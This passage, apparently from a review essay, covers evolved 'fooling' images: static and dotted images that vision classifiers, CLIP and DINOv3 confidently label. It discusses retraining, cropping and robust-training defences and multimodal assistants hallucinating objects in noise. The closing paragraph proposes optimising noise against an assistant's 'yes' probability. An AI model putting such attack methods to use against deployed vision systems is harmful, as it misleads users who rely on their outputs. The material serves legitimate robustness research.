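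| ViT-B/16, static (50,000 queries) | 99.13% | 99.89% |
| ViT-B/16, SPOOF | 99.41% | 99.99% |

Retraining changed the mean by less than six percentage points in eight of the nine cases, and the mean rose in five. SPOOF still reached high confidence but needed more queries. The exception is static on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. The median for static stayed above 99% on the other two networks.

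Gupta, Adami and Dolson conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, although in their abstract they describe partial resistance. The abstract is the better summary, because a drop from 79.51% to 2.60% is large and at most a third of ResNet-50's classes could still have had static scoring above 50%. The stronger claim is correct if attackers can choose their method, since those who fail with static can switch to dots, and SPOOF averaged 82.47% against the same retrained network. Against static alone, retraining clearly worked on one network and failed on the other two, and those failures still need explaining.

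The difference may come from how each network reaches its last layer. ResNet-50 averages its features over 49 positions in the image before it computes the class scores. Static has much the same texture everywhere, so the average may contain a sign of noise that small pixel changes can't remove and that a retrained last layer can use. AlexNet does not average in this way, and ViT-B/16 computes its scores from a single list of numbers that attention has filled selectively. In both networks, the search could therefore keep signs of noise from reaching the last layer. This conjecture could be tested by making AlexNet or the transformer average its features over the whole image, which should make static easier to reject.

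Borji provides some indirect support, using pictures that a gradient-based search had moved far from the original photographs without changing the network's label. A detector measured how unusual each picture's internal features were. It caught all of the pictures on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, here trained on CIFAR-10, but only 43 to 50% on a small vision transformer. Off-manifold images thus stood out less in the transformer's features, just as static apparently did for the retrained last layer of ViT-B/16. But when Borji added the detector's score to what the search minimised, detection on ResNet-18 fell from 100% to zero, with no loss in the network's confidence.

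The test also covers only a weak form of retraining, in which only the last layer changes. This lowered the mean confidence for CPPN images from 76.74% to 71.39%, whereas retraining AlexNet with CPPN images in 2014 had lowered its median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. With the earlier layers frozen, the network cannot learn new features for detecting fooling images and can use only those it learned for telling objects apart. Retraining every layer might work much better against static, and Gupta, Adami and Dolson's result does not rule that out. It might also fail after a few rounds, as it did on LeNet.

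The slight rise on ViT-B/16 may have occurred because ten rounds of ordinary training enlarged the weights in the new last layer, making the network more confident in general. The transformer normalises its features to a standard scale just before that layer, which limits the margin. Since the other layers were frozen, only larger weights in the last layer could have raised that limit.

### Why the transformer might be easiest to fool

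ViT-B/16 was the easiest network to fool in most of the tests, but AlexNet gave CPPN images higher confidence at both budgets and had a slightly higher median confidence for static at 50,000 queries. The transformer stood out because static fooled it quickly and failed for few classes.

This is more surprising because ViT-B/16's normalisation limits its margin. Hein and colleagues' theorem relies on a margin that grows without limit, so it does not cover this network. Fooling evidently does not require unlimited growth. The search only needs to find an image where the margin reaches about 11.5, which is enough for 99% confidence.

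The first layer may be part of the reason. ViT-B/16 begins with weighted sums of all 768 colour values in a square, so a change to any one value shifts those sums directly. A convolutional network begins by comparing pixels with their close neighbours, and features built on edges and textures may respond less usefully to unrelated dots. Attention could add to the effect by letting a few squares with helpful patterns dominate the result. SPOOF kept about three times as many changes on the transformer as on ResNet-50, which is consistent with both ideas, but nobody has tested either by altering one part of the network at a time.

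Training could matter as much as architecture, because networks of different designs usually go through different training procedures, which affect how confident they are. With one transformer and two convolutional networks, the experiment cannot separate the two influences or show that transformers in general are easier to fool. In Borji's test of a small transformer and convolutional networks, the attack succeeded on practically every picture for all of them, so the transformer was no more vulnerable by that measure. Its images were the most model-specific, however. At the largest changes, other networks kept the label for only 15% as many of its images as they did for ordinary pictures, compared with 41% for ResNet-18 and 21% for a second convolutional network.

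Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, found the same weakness in models that do not process images. They used strings of nine instructions from Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and evolve. An exhaustive search had already identified every string of this length that can replicate, 36,171 out of about 5.4 trillion. Gupta and Adami trained a small fully connected network to tell replicators from random strings, and it was 99.97% accurate on a balanced test set. A hill climber that changed one instruction at a time then raised the network's confidence that the string was a replicator to 100% within 150 queries in all 1,560 runs, but none of the final strings could replicate.

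This experiment has an advantage over fooling images, because the right answer for every string is known and nobody has to judge what a picture looks like. However, most of the strings differed from the nearest replicator in only three or four of their nine positions, so they are more like distorted digits than static. Gupta and Adami also fooled convolutional networks, transformers, support vector machines and logistic regression, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, were slightly more resistant. They conclude that all machine-learning methods share the vulnerability. Their tests don't establish anything that broad, but they make it unlikely that attention is the root cause.

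### Nearly blank images and CLIP

In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (October 2026), Gupta, Pandya and colleagues applied the hill climber to models without a fixed list of classes. CLIP models turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, and are trained on captioned pictures from the web to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To classify a picture, a program compares it with captions such as "a photo of a robin" and picks the closest.

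The search maximised the cosine similarity between the image and one caption, rather than a classifier's confidence. It started from a white canvas, tried 50,000 changes to single colour values, and kept each one that raised the cosine. On a CLIP model with the ViT-B/16 design, it altered an average of 0.29% of the values, or about 440. The mean cosine rose from 0.18 to 0.33, higher than for real photographs of the same class. Of the 1,000 ImageNet captions, 94.1% ended up as the closest match to the image evolved for them. When the researchers scattered the same number of changes at random, the rate was 0.1%, the same as guessing. Selecting which changes to keep was therefore essential, as it had been for static in 2014.

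The starting canvas mattered far more than it had for ordinary classifiers:

| Starting canvas | Target caption ranked first | Colour values changed (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 0.29% |
| Black | 35.3% | 0.11% |
| Random pixels | 0.1% | 0.03% |

When the search started from random pixels, only about 45 of 50,000 attempted changes helped, and the cosine similarity hardly moved. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues suggest that a few dots can determine the embedding of a plain image but have little effect on a noisy one. At face value, this suggests that CLIP is hard to fool with noise, although a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet was the easiest model to fool.

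The comparison is slightly biased against static. This search changes each value at most once and never combines changes, while evolution with the direct encoding starts by altering a tenth of the numbers in every child. Changing a single value in a noisy image might not help, even if changing 15,000 together often does. The searches also have different goals. A classifier's confidence can rise because the scores of rival classes fall, but the CLIP search rewarded only a higher cosine with the target caption. Running the 2014 direct encoding against CLIP, with the caption's softmax confidence as the fitness, would show whether evolved static works on CLIP.

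The dotted images were fragile. With CLIP and 64 of the ImageNet captions, the original images succeeded 93.8% of the time. Saving them as JPEG files at quality 75 reduced the rate to 14.1%, blurring them slightly reduced it to 18.8%, and cropping them to the central 90% reduced it to 4.7%. They also failed on other models. Images made for one version of CLIP ranked first only 1.1% of the time on another version that divides pictures into larger squares. The evolved noise that Hitaj and colleagues tested was similarly fragile. One simple safeguard would be to compare the results from two models, or from the original image and a slightly cropped copy. An attacker who knew about the safeguard could include it in the search, but this would make the search harder.

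Larger models were somewhat harder to fool in DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn from pictures without captions. The success rate fell from 96.5% on the smallest version tested to 85.8% on the middle one and 72.5% on the largest. These models share the same basic design, so this range is another reason not to treat the result for one ViT-B/16 as typical of transformers.

*CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023), an earlier attack on CLIP, searched for single images that match many captions at once, both by evolving the inputs of an image generator and by using gradients. The images sometimes matched related captions that the search had not targeted. As a defence, the researchers trained the model to map off-manifold images to a special marker, which is similar to adding a "none of these" class. Because the images came from a generator or from gradients, they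 provide little evidence about whether random changes to individual pixels would succeed.

### Robust classifiers and multimodal assistants

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier resist small changes to an image. It alters each training photograph in the most damaging way allowed and teaches the network to keep the correct label. The robust ImageNet networks that Reznik and Sipper tested were trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 in every colour value. Static differs from any photograph by far more than that, so this training doesn't directly lower a network's confidence when classifying it.

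Two pieces of evidence suggest the indirect effect is also limited. Borji tested an adversarially trained network that kept the right label for 45% of photographs under a standard attack, compared with 0% for the ordinary version. Both networks still gave full confidence to every picture that the search had turned into noise. Across all the defences tested, resistance to small changes was unrelated to resistance to large ones. The search started from photographs and followed gradients, but the result shows that a robust network can be highly confident in something that looks like coloured noise.

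The second comes from earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that Reznik and Sipper describe. That work used gradients on individual pixels to find images that two networks confidently put in different classes. When only one of the networks was robust, people tended to agree with it. The images were often unrecognisable, much like fooling images, if both networks were robust. Those networks had trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and finding images that two networks classify differently is harder than fooling one network.

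Reznik and Sipper also used evolution but deliberately avoided static. Their algorithm evolved 130 numbers that control BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. They argue that unrecognisable images are a less direct test of where a network draws its boundaries, because it was trained only to tell objects from one another, not from things that aren't objects. On the pictures each robust network had helped to generate, it agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other people's judgements predicted the same choices about 86% of the time. Robustly trained networks therefore still disagree widely with people even on pictures that people can classify, which makes robust training an unpromising defence against static. A direct test would run the 2014 direct encoding, with 50,000 queries per class, on the robust version of ViT-B/16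 that Reznik and Sipper used.

Unlike AlexNet, multimodal assistants, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, can say that an object isn't there. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which the picture was Gaussian noise and the correct answer to every question was "no". The assistants handled direct questions about objects well, but their accuracy dropped by an average of 59 to 60% on harder questions about the visual context or hypothetical changes to the scene. In a separate experiment, the models' attention to the image stayed near zero as they generated text. The researchers suspect this is a key reason such models report objects that aren't there.

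The noise in that test was random, like the starting population of an evolutionary run, and nobody had optimised it against the assistants. LeNet was only moderately confident in similar noise, but evolution raised its confidence to 99.99%. An assistant that correctly answers that random static contains no robin might therefore answer differently after 50,000 rounds of selection, particularly if the attacker can read the probability it assigns to "yes" and use that as the fitness.
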